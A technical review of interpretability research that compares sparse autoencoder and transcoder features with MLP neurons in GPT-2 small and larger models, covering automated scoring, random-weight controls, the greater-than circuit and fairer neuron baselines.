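Detection and fuzzing need a clear distinction between active and inactive units, which GELU neurons and their relatives do not provide. Paulo and colleagues dealt with this by counting a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the most active in its layer. These are thresholded neurons, here with a limit of 32 or 256 per token. The table gives median scores:

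| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the MLP, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 most active neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE on the residual stream, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256 most active neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |

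Descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both tests, so the Llama neurons were barely better than chance. The Llama figures are more relevant because the SAE and the neurons come from the same part of the model. But both models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two signals. GPT-2 small's neurons are simpler, so they might score higher.

Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison is less useful for judging neurons because it covers the residual stream of Pythia-70M, whose axes are not neurons. They used simulation to score 150 SAE features from each layer against 150 directions from each of several other methods, including random directions and the stream's own 512 axes. The axes were no more interpretable than random directions. SAE features scored much higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank through the model and was minimal in the last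 layer.

Scores for individual features also varied widely. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which the researchers listed without selecting good examples, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second as "actions performed by a subject or object", which is too vague to predict much.

The researchers had what they called mixed success when they used the same method on MLP layers. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired.

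Bricken and colleagues' automated tests agreed with their human rating. Anthropic's Claude predicted activations better from descriptions of features than from descriptions of neurons. In another test, Claude used a description of a feature or neuron to pick which tokens from a list it would make more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, with guessing at 50%. This is stronger evidence than a good description of the input alone, because SAE training uses the activations but not their later effects in the model.

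A unit with a low score can still be interpretable. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activates it, but when they increased its activation, the model produced words related to reputation. On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had effects that were slightly easier to describe. Scores based only on input text could also miss neurons of this kind.

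### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, in random order and without knowing which type each was. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, and another 8 of each possibly interpretable. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a difference of three.

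The transcoder and the SAE differed more in the kind of feature they had. Of the interpretable features, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Without these, the transcoder had 35 interpretable features and the SAE had 22. The raters saw only the text that activated each feature most strongly, so features with several meanings may have looked simpler than they were.

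In the 2025 study that introduced skip transcoders, Paulo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The most relevant model is Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size. With 32,768 features and 32 of them active per token, the scores were:

| Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 |
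| Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 |

The fuzzing and detection scores come from about 500 features, and the simulation scores from 50. Transcoder descriptions also remained more accurate on weak activations. The study did not score Pythia-160M's neurons, so it can't show how much either dictionary improves on them.

The closest evidence for GPT-2 small is a set of nine blind case studies by Dunefsky and colleagues. They picked transcoder features at random from layer 8 and tried to work out what each one detects without reading any text that activates it. For each feature, they traced which earlier features contributed to it and used the model's token embeddings to find which tokens those earlier features respond to.

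For feature 355, the current token contributed through features that respond to semicolons, and earlier tokens contributed through features for years such as 1973, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text that activated it most strongly and found passages such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This is a demanding test because the explanation came from the weights and the activity of other features. But the researchers did not try it on neurons, and nine features are too few to judge how readable the other 24,567 in that layer are.

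### Strong activations and single tokens

A description based only on strong activations can miss much of what a unit does. One Gemma 2 9B feature fires most strongly on buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, but also fires on "buff" and Buffy, the television character. In the 2024 study, Paulo and colleagues had the explainer describe this feature twice. The description based on its strongest activations mentioned only the first meaning and scored 0.80 on fuzzing. The one based on the whole range of activations included the other words and scored 0.95.

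Sampling from the whole range can also make a description worse. Another feature fires most strongly on text about food, often leftovers. The explainer's description scored 0.89 when it was based on the feature's strongest activations, but a random sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, with a fuzzing score of 0.57. Across the test features, sampling from the whole range did modestly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73.

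If both the description and the test use mostly strong activations, a unit that responds to several things can score as if it responded to only one. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by testing only on random passages. Scores fell considerably, but SAE features still scored higher than the other directions. Sparse features rarely fire in random passages, so this test probably underestimates how interpretable they are.

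Randomly chosen passages in which the unit doesn't fire may not reveal that a description is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only when it means the side of a river, but the description is just "the word 'bank'". If the word occurs once in 10,000 tokens, 100 random passages of 32 tokens will contain it only 0.3 times on average. The test usually won't include a financial bank, so the description can get a nearly perfect score.

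EleutherAI warns that this problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. A better test would include passages that look similar but don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such passages using features with similar decoder vectors.

The bias probably favours features over neurons, since a neuron that responds to many things gives a description more chances to fail. Bricken and colleagues found that 88% of features' activations on random examples were zero, compared with 54% for neurons. When they weighted each example by how often it would occur in ordinary text, most of the weight went to tokens on which the features were inactive. Many features' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores were less affected. Even a few false alarms ruin the correlation when activations are so rare, so these low scores do not mean that the features were uninterpretable.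 But the size of the gap between features and neurons does depend on how researchers choose the test examples.

### Features from untrained models

An SAE learns features even from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. Some copies had weights with the same mean and variance as the trained model's, with or without the trained token embeddings, and others were the models before any training. They scored 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing.

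In Pythia-70M, the random models scored lower than the trained model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in Pythia-6.9B the scores overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token appeared, and scores fell close to chance.

The random-network control helps explain the result, because even a random network passes on information about which token it received, and an SAE can learn a feature for each common token. Such features are easy to describe and predict.

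Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how concentrated each feature's activation was on particular tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend more on meaning and context. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

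Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar test by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score for predicted activations than features from the trained model, because more of them fired on a single token. The trained model's features scored higher in human ratings and in the test of likely next tokens, where their median accuracy was 74%, compared with 53% for the trained model's neurons and 50% for the shuffled model's features.

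They also compared activation scores after leaving out the single-token features. The trained model's remaining features scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about the same as neurons. So single-token features can't account for all of the features' advantage over neurons in this model.

Both experiments show that a good score for a GPT-2 small dictionary would need a similar control. One could shuffle GPT-2 small's weights, train transcoders on the shuffled MLP layers in the same way, and compare the scores. The layer 0 transcoder would be especially worth checking because Dunefsky and colleagues note that its features tend to respond to single tokens.

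### How repeatable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE evaluations, including an automated interpretability score based on Paulo and colleagues' method. Chanin computed this score five times, with different random seeds, for an SAE with about 65,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. From this Chanin calculated that two SAEs need to differ in score by at least 0.016 for a single run of each to show a reliable difference.

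The 0.24 gap between features and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is 15 times that threshold, and the 0.108 gap between the transcoder and the SAE in Pythia-160M is nearly 7 times the threshold. Those studies used different models and settings, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but random variation in scoring is very unlikely to explain gaps that large.

Chanin also trained four similar versions of an SAE, each from three random starting points, and scored them throughout training. The differences in automated interpretability scores between versions were too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs and between checkpoints. The score is therefore little help in choosing between two similar transcoders for GPT-2 small.

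A repeatable score doesn't necessarily measure the right thing. Chanin tested several other measures on synthetic data with known features, but could not test automated interpretability this way because the synthetic features have no natural-language meaning for a model to describe.

### Eight times as many units

With 24,576 features per layer, GPT-2 small's 12 layers have 294,912 features, compared with 36,864 MLP neurons. Even if features score higher on average than neurons, explaining them all could therefore take more work and leave more units unexplained. In the blind rating of Pythia-410M, 18% of the transcoder features were not clearly interpretable. The same proportion of GPT-2 small's features would be about 53,000, which is more than its number of neurons.

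Describing the units automatically is cheap. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues give for fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B, scoring one description per unit would cost about $250 for all the neurons and $2,000 for all the features. But at two minutes per unit, one person working full time would need about eight months to check the neurons by hand, and more than five years to check the features.

But nobody needs all the features to explain one prediction. If 50 are active per layer, an explanation of what the MLP layers do on a token has at most 600 features to consider, while nearly all 36,864 neurons are at least slightly active. One way to weigh the two costs is to count how much information it takes to state which units are active and how strongly. If a layer has N units and each strength takes b bits, then

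bits per token = L0 × (log₂ N + b).

With b = 8, an L0 of 50 and 24,576 features, this gives 50 × (14.6 + 8), or about 1,130 bits. Listing the strengths of all 3,072 neurons takes 24,576 bits, and listing only the 256 strongest, with their positions in the layer, takes about 5,000 bits. Multiplying the number of units by eight adds only 3 bits for each active unit, so the number of active units matters far more than the width. These figures are estimates based on an assumed L0 of 50.

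This kind of calculation belongs to a family of measures based on description length, which judge an explanation partly by how short it is. Paulo and colleagues cite Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey's 2024 work on SAEs, which uses this approach. A complete version would add the length of the dictionary and the information needed to correct its reconstruction error. Otherwise, a dictionary could score better by leaving more out. Comparing a dictionary with thresholded neurons would likewise be fair only if both damaged the model's predictions equally.

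Wider dictionaries can also raise scores by splitting broad features into narrower ones. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Some of these distinctions reflect the model's behavior, since it makes different predictions after digits and letters. But in one of their dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Each may be easy to describe, yet a person would have to understand all of them to know how the model handles "the".

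The larger number of units does not explain the whole advantage. Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries of several sizes on Pythia-70M's residual stream, including some with fewer features than the stream has dimensions. For the MLP layers, they scored dictionaries with as many features as neurons, and many of those features were still more interpretable than the neurons. When they doubled the number of features, in some layers fewer than half were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

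## Testing features against neurons on a known circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small usually completes the year with two digits greater than 37. Researchers had traced this behaviour to particular parts of the model, down to individual MLP neurons, before anyone published transcoders for GPT-2 small. Their results can be used to test whether features explain the same computation with fewer units than neurons do.

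### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", drawing the noun from a list of 120. The model reads "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", so its next token should be a two-digit number above 32. For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of the two-digit tokens above the start year's last two digits and subtracted those of the other two-digit tokens. This probability difference can range from −1 to 1, and the model averaged 0.82.

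They used path patching to find the components responsible. They gave a component the input it would have had if the start year ended in 01, and let the change reach the output only along a chosen path. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the probability difference falls.

In the resulting circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the last token, where MLPs 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. When only the paths in this circuit carried the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, the probability difference was still 0.73. If the prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started, the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts later years, so the circuit does not perform general arithmetic.

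MLP 10, in the eleventh layer, affects the output mostly through its direct path. Patching that path cut performance by 56%, compared with 16% for patching its paths through layer 11. Hanna and colleagues therefore patched the direct path of each of its 3,072 neurons. Most had almost no effect, and none of the important ones computed greater-than alone. A neuron's activation only scales a fixed output vector, so its direct effects on the end years stay in the same proportions whatever the start year, but which end years are correct depends on the start year.

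The important neurons each did a different part of the task. The fourth most important always favoured late years. The tenth lowered the scores of all years when the start year was among the last ten or so, which leave few correct answers. Together, the top ten produced a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one.

A transcoder feature also has a fixed output vector, so it can't compute greater-than alone. But several such units together can produce a cut-off that moves with the start year. Suppose one fires for start years of 20 and above and lowers the logits for all end years up to 20, while another fires for 40 and above and lowers the logits for all end years up to 40. A start year of 25 activates only the first, and 45 activates both. More units with closer thresholds would give a finer cut-off. The comparison between features and neurons is therefore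 about how many of each are needed to compute greater-than.

### Reading connections from the weights

To build a circuit from transcoder features, one needs to know how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later layer. Let zᵢ be the earlier feature's activation, dᵢ its decoder vector and eⱼ the later feature's encoder vector. At the same token, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is

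zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

This works because the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all the earlier components. The later feature computes ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ), and x contains this sum, so eⱼ · x splits into one term per component. If a transcoder replaces an earlier MLP, that MLP's term splits again into one term per feature. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the layer normalisation in between as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the activations.

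The dot product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the weights, so only zᵢ changes from text to text. In a small example with vectors of three numbers, the later feature has the encoder vector (2, 1, −1) and a bias of −3.

| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Dot product | Activation on text 1 | Activation on text 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | (0, −1, 1) | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 1 | 0 |

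On text 1, S contributes 6 and Q contributes −2, so the later feature's activation is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. On text 2, S contributes 2 and Q contributes nothing, so the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the later feature stays off. The connection strengths, 2 and −2, are the same for both texts.

SAEs do not allow this, because the original neurons remain between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it. Suppose feature A, before the MLP, has an activation of 1. Two neurons compute max(0, A + r) and max(0, A + r − 2), where r is the contribution from the rest of the text. Feature B, after the MLP, receives the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's.

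| r | First neuron | Second neuron | Change in B's input per unit of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The same feature at the same strength can raise B, lower it or have no effect on it, because the connection in GPT-2 small runs through 3,072 neurons whose slopes all depend on the text. An average effect over many texts could be wrong for any one of them.

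A large dot product between two transcoder features doesn't prove that the connection matters, since the features might never fire on the same text. An early write-up of the project compared the strongest connections according to the weights with the strongest average contributions on real text. For one layer-5 feature, the two top-ten lists of layer-0 features had six in common. For one layer-8 feature, the top-ten lists of layer-2 features had three in common, and the top-50 lists had only seven. Even this overlap is far above chance with 24,576 features to choose from, but the weights alone are an unreliable guide to what happens on real text.

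*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the formula describes the transcoder, so it describes the MLP layer only as accurately as the transcoder imitates it. That accuracy varies between models. The review notes that the release of Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, reported that transcoders did worse than MLP-output SAEs on six layers of Gemma 2 2B, unlike the results for GPT-2 small.

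### From tokens to features and back

A similar calculation connects features to the vocabulary. A feature's de-embedding is the list of dot products between its encoder vector and each of GPT-2 small's 50,257 token embeddings. The tokens with the highest values would activate the feature most through their direct effect. Dunefsky and colleagues used de-embeddings to find the Polish surname feature in layer 0.

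Direct logit attribution does the same for the output. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. A feature's direct effect on a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the token's unembedding vector. If that dot product is 0.5 for "45" and −0.3 for "20", an activation of 4 raises the first logit by 2 and lowers the second by 1.2. Hanna and colleagues used essentially the same calculation for neurons. Direct logit attribution leaves out effects through later layers and the final layer normalisation.

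In the greater-than circuit, the start year is at an earlier position and has to reach MLP 10 through an attention head. De-embedding an MLP 10 feature would not be enough, so Dunefsky and colleagues included the head's weights in the calculation. For each MLP 10 feature, they found the ten layer-0 features with the strongest connections to it through head 1 of layer 9. They then added up those features' de-embedding scores for the two-digit tokens, weighted by connection strength.

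### Features and neurons in MLP 10

Dunefsky and colleagues began with one prompt, for which the strongest paths to the answer ran through features in MLP 10, which received information through head 1 of layer 9, one of the heads that Hanna and colleagues had identified. Dunefsky's team then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is two digits.

They looked at the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across these prompts. The layer-0 features most strongly connected to them had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens, even when the connections were calculated from the weights alone. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 100 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The features suggested a simple mechanism, similar to the staircase above, in which each feature responds to start years in a certain range and makes the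 years that follow more likely.

The researchers ranked the transcoder's features and the original layer's neurons by variance across the 100 prompts and took the top 100 of each. For every k from 1 to 100, they set all but the top k features to zero and measured the mean probability difference, then did the same with the neurons. They calculated the probabilities over the two-digit tokens alone, so the scores are not directly comparable with Hanna and colleagues' 0.82.

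With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. But the transcoder never recovered all of it, and its score fell sharply when the 24th feature, number 5315, was added. Unlike the three most variable features, feature 5315 raised the logits of all the year tokens about equally. The researchers suggested that this might explain the drop, and also plotted the transcoder's performance without that feature.

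However, an exactly equal increase in the logits can't explain the drop by itself. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and adding 5 to both logits doesn't change them. The feature must have caused the drop through small differences between the years, through layer 11 or through the final layer normalisation. For example, a large shared contribution could cause the normalisation to shrink the rest of the signal. If this halved the difference between the two logits, the probabilities would become 62% and 38%.

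The researchers removed feature 5315 after seeing that it lowered the score, but they made no similar correction for neurons. The curve that includes the feature is therefore the fairer comparison, though the curve without it is useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Ranking by variance

The variance of a unit's activation doesn't measure how much the unit matters. Ranking by variance would put a neuron that varies between 0 and 4 above one that varies between 0 and 1, even if the first writes a vector that affects all years equally and the second writes one that strongly promotes later years. Features such as 5315 have the same problem, so it is hard to tell whether the ranking makes features or neurons look better.

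Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the task. Their top ten would be a stronger baseline for ten features than the ten most variable neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues did not test this, but the transcoder could well keep its advantage, since those ten neurons still produced only a rough version of greater-than. A ranking by effect should also use separate prompts from the final test, especially since there are eight times as many features as neurons to choose from.

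Setting units to zero probably hurts neurons more than transcoder features. An inactive transcoder feature is already at zero, so removing it changes nothing. Keeping only ten GELU neurons means removing the contributions of the other 3,062. Most of these are small, but together they include a constant part that the transcoder's decoder bias can still supply. Mean ablation would avoid most of this problem.

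Another option is to use values from a different real prompt, as Hanna and colleagues did with start years ending in 01. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also uses this approach. One argument for it is that each component then has a value it would actually take.

The result is therefore good evidence that a few features can compactly describe MLP 10 on this task, but weaker evidence that neurons can't. Features and neurons may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features in newer models closely match single neurons.

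### The blind case studies

The greater-than test started from a behaviour that researchers already understood, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues' blind case studies of layer 8 started from unfamiliar features. In the case studies, the researchers could use activations on real prompts but could not read the prompts, so they could not guess a feature's meaning from its examples and then look for a circuit to match.

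Feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. On one chosen prompt, its activation was 11.91 at token 37. The positions of the contributing features showed the order of the pattern: an opening bracket at token 31, a surname at token 35, a year at token 36 and the semicolon at token 37. The surname contribution came from a layer-6 feature most strongly connected to two layer-0 features, one for mainly Eastern European surnames and one for English ones. On a second prompt, the contributing features again included ones for the bracket, year and semicolon, along with one for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer".

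The features the researchers traced led them to guess the right description of feature 355, but accounted for much less than its full activation. On the input "(Leisman, 1976;", the feature had an activation of 12.5 in the original model and 4.9 when the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders.

The table lists all nine studies.

| Feature | Guess from the circuit | What the text showed | Researchers' verdict |
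| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The word "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Largely unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
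| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases such as "with a total estimated" | A feature that depends on local context | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

Five of the nine count as successes, including feature 6414, which the researchers correctly predicted would be hard to interpret. That prediction supports the method, but it doesn't show that the feature is a useful unit of explanation.

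The word "blind" also needs qualification, because layer-0 features often respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones can reveal much of the prompt. The researchers noticed this and, in seven of the studies, barred themselves from using the activity of layer-0 features on the prompt. The study of feature 355 had no such restriction. Both failures came from the restricted studies, but so did four of the five successes.

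Replacing MLPs with transcoders can weaken a distinction that the original model makes. In the original model, feature 235's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball", a ratio of about 25. After the researchers replaced the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, a ratio of less than 2. A circuit made only of transcoder features could therefore explain why the feature responds to "caught" but not why it barely activates on "He caught the ball" in the original model.

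In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work, using several transcoders, including Dunefsky and colleagues' for GPT-2 small. Their method collects tokens with unusually high de-embedding scores for a feature, along with the tokens that describe the earlier features most strongly connected to it. It then runs these tokens through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

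This method described 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, compared with 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The check is needed because some connections that look strong in the weights don't hold in every context. It also limits the method to features that particular tokens can activate reliably. A feature for semicolons inside citations could fail the check if a semicolon alone did not activate it.

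### How attention patterns are left out

An attention head computes how much to take from each earlier token and what to copy from it. Dunefsky and colleagues' method traces what the head copies but treats the amounts, known as the attention pattern, as fixed. In the study of feature 355, the method could show that a head copied a surname from two tokens back, but not why the head attended to that token. It also doesn't explain why the year came through head 6 of layer 5 in one prompt and head 9 of layer 2 in the other.

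Attention patterns matter in the greater-than circuit too. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads generally attend to the start year's last two digits, but how strongly they do so depends on the year, with fairly weak attention for start years ending in 01. When they altered the signals that determine the attention pattern, performance fell by 15%. An account of MLP 10 that takes the attention pattern as given omits this part of the behaviour, whether it uses features or neurons.

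This gap remains in more recent work such as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also holds attention patterns fixed at their values on a given prompt. Reconstruction error, which researchers represent with error nodes, is a separate gap.

Neither of Dunefsky and colleagues' studies covers the whole model. The greater-than test removes features and neurons only in MLP 10, although MLPs 8, 9 and 11 are also part of the circuit. The blind case studies explain what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the prediction.

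### Countries and continents

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, got a less favourable result for features. They tested whether features could separate a city's country from its continent. For example, running the model on Toronto with the country features set to their values for Tokyo should change the model's answer for Toronto's country to Japan but leave its answer for the continent as North America. Setting the continent features instead should change only the continent.

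GPT-2 small is poor at geography, so the researchers put five solved examples before each question and kept only 40 cities for which the model gave the correct country and continent. They trained a mask to choose which features to change, then tested it on pairs of cities not used in training. The disentangle score averages the accuracy on the fact that should change and the accuracy on the fact that should stay the same.

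The "neurons" in this study are not MLP neurons. They are the 768 axes of the residual stream at the city's token, and all the SAEs were trained on the residual stream as well. The comparison also included distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions specifically for the task and so shows what is possible. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Units | Layer 1, changing country | Layer 1, changing continent | Layer 5, changing country | Layer 5, changing continent |
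| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream axes | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Standard SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| End-to-end SAE | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| End-to-end SAE with later-layer penalty | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |

Only OpenAI's SAE matched the residual stream's axes, and the others did worse. This is a poor result for the SAEs, because those axes are arbitrary and should be easy to beat. The high DAS scores show that the two facts have separate directions, which the SAEs could in principle have found.

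The axes and OpenAI's SAE may not both have been moderately successful, even though they tied at about 72%. To change the country in layer 1, the mask replaced 89% of the axes. The model then gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the right continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask replaced 12% of the axes. The model then kept the right country 97% of the time but gave the new continent only 48% of the time.

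Replacing the whole vector or none of it could give similar results. Either choice would get one fact right almost every time and the other whenever the two cities were on the same continent. If 45% of the pairs were on the same continent, both choices would score about 72%. The accuracies for OpenAI's SAE were very similar to those for the axes, so neither may have separated the two facts much.

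Reconstruction error also puts the SAEs at a disadvantage. The axes reproduce the residual stream exactly, but when the standard SAE's reconstruction replaced the stream in layer 1, the model kept about half of its correct answers before any intervention. With OpenAI's SAE, it kept 95%. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect lost information as well as badly separated features.

Mueller and colleagues later found a similar pattern in larger models, again using "neuron" to mean one dimension of any hidden vector. For example, they tried to change Gemma 2 2B's answers to easy science questions by intervening on its residual stream. Interventions on the standard axes succeeded 82% of the time on average across layers, compared with 70% for SAE features.

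These results are evidence against assuming that interpretable features are also good units for controlling a model's behavior, but they do not compare transcoder features with MLP neurons. The greater-than circuit would allow a direct test. A researcher could set a few features or neurons in MLP 10 to the values they have when the start year is 1760, then measure how far the cut-off moves on a prompt whose start year is 1737.

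## Giving neurons a fair comparison

In the greater-than test on MLP 10, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked neurons by variance and set the unused ones to zero. Both choices may have made the neurons look worse than they are. Other comparisons between features and neurons have similar weaknesses. Since 2025, several groups have built stronger neuron baselines, and the advantage of learned features has often shrunk or disappeared.

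Almost all the new results come from larger models with a different kind of MLP layer. One study includes a GPT-2 model without giving its size, and one audit covers GPT-2 XL. The greater-than test is still the most direct comparison on GPT-2 small.

### The MLP layer as a narrow transcoder

Since a neuron has the same three parts as a transcoder feature, GPT-2 small's MLP layer is already a transcoder with 3,072 units, one eighth as many as in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders. It just isn't sparse. The simplest way to make it sparse is to keep only the k most active neurons for each token:

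MLPₖ(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with j running over the k neurons with the largest activations aⱼ.

To compare thresholded neurons with a transcoder that has an L0 of 50, one would keep k = 50 neurons on each token. The match is not perfect, because the number of active features in a transcoder trained with an L1 penalty varies from token to token, while k is fixed. Alternatively, one could keep every neuron above a fixed activation level, chosen so that 50 neurons are active on average.

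The formula sets the discarded neurons to zero, which does more damage than it might seem. Suppose 3,000 discarded neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and their output vectors have a length of 1 and point in unrelated directions. Together they write a vector about 5.5 long (0.1 × √3,000), which is more than a single neuron writes with an activation of 5. Part of this vector is the same for every token, and a fair baseline should supply that part, as a transcoder's decoder bias does:

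MLPₖ(x) = c + Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ (aⱼ − mⱼ)vⱼ.

The first sum runs over all 3,072 neurons and the second over the k most active. Here mⱼ is neuron j's average activation on the tokens where it is not among the top k. A neuron at −0.1 on 99% of tokens and at 5 on the rest averages −0.049 overall but −0.1 when discarded, which is the value the substitute should use.

The largest activation does not always make the largest contribution, because output vectors differ in length:

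| Neuron | Activation | Length of output vector | Length of contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

With k = 2, ranking by activation keeps A and B, while ranking by contribution keeps A and C. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki et al., 2025) tested both rankings and found almost no difference in how well the neurons could detect properties of text. The choice of ranking could still affect the accuracy of the layer's output.

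### Positive and negative activations in gated layers

Newer models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen use gated MLPs, where each neuron has two input vectors instead of one. If g is the dot product of x with the gate vector and u is its dot product with the other input vector, called the up vector, the activation is

a = σ(g) × u,

where σ is GELU or a similar function. For g = 3, σ(g) is about 3. The activation is then about 6 if u is 2 and about −6 if u is −2. Both are strong activations, and they write in opposite directions along the same output vector. In GPT-2 small, a neuron's activation can't go below about −0.17, so only its positive activations can be strong.

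A gated neuron's positive and negative activations also come from different inputs. The activation is most sensitive to changes in x along the sum of the gate and up vectors when g and u are both 3, and along their difference when g is 3 and u is −3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that a neuron's gate and up vectors are roughly perpendicular in the models it examined, as are their sum and difference. A gated neuron can therefore detect two unrelated things, one with each sign, and treating it as a single unit makes it look more mixed than necessary.

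A fair baseline for a gated layer counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, so a layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons has 20,480 units. For GPT-2 small, splitting by sign would only add 3,072 units per layer that are never strongly active, so one unit per neuron is enough.

### Neurons on benchmarks made for SAEs

Ye and colleagues ran MLP neurons through SAEBench, the set of SAE evaluations whose reliability Chanin later tested. They used five models, including one listed only as GPT-2, but their main results are for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. The table shows how much of the variance each set of units explained and how accurately a classifier could detect properties of text, such as sentiment, from a few of them:

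| Units | Gemma 2 2B, variance explained | Gemma 2 2B, detection | Llama 3.1 8B, variance explained | Llama 3.1 8B, detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.846 | 0.59 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.854 | Not tested | Not tested |
| All neurons | 1 | 0.827 | 1 | 0.876 |
| 10 most active neurons | 0.16 | 0.768 | 0.24 | 0.832 |
| Model with random weights | 1 | 0.798 | 1 | 0.837 |

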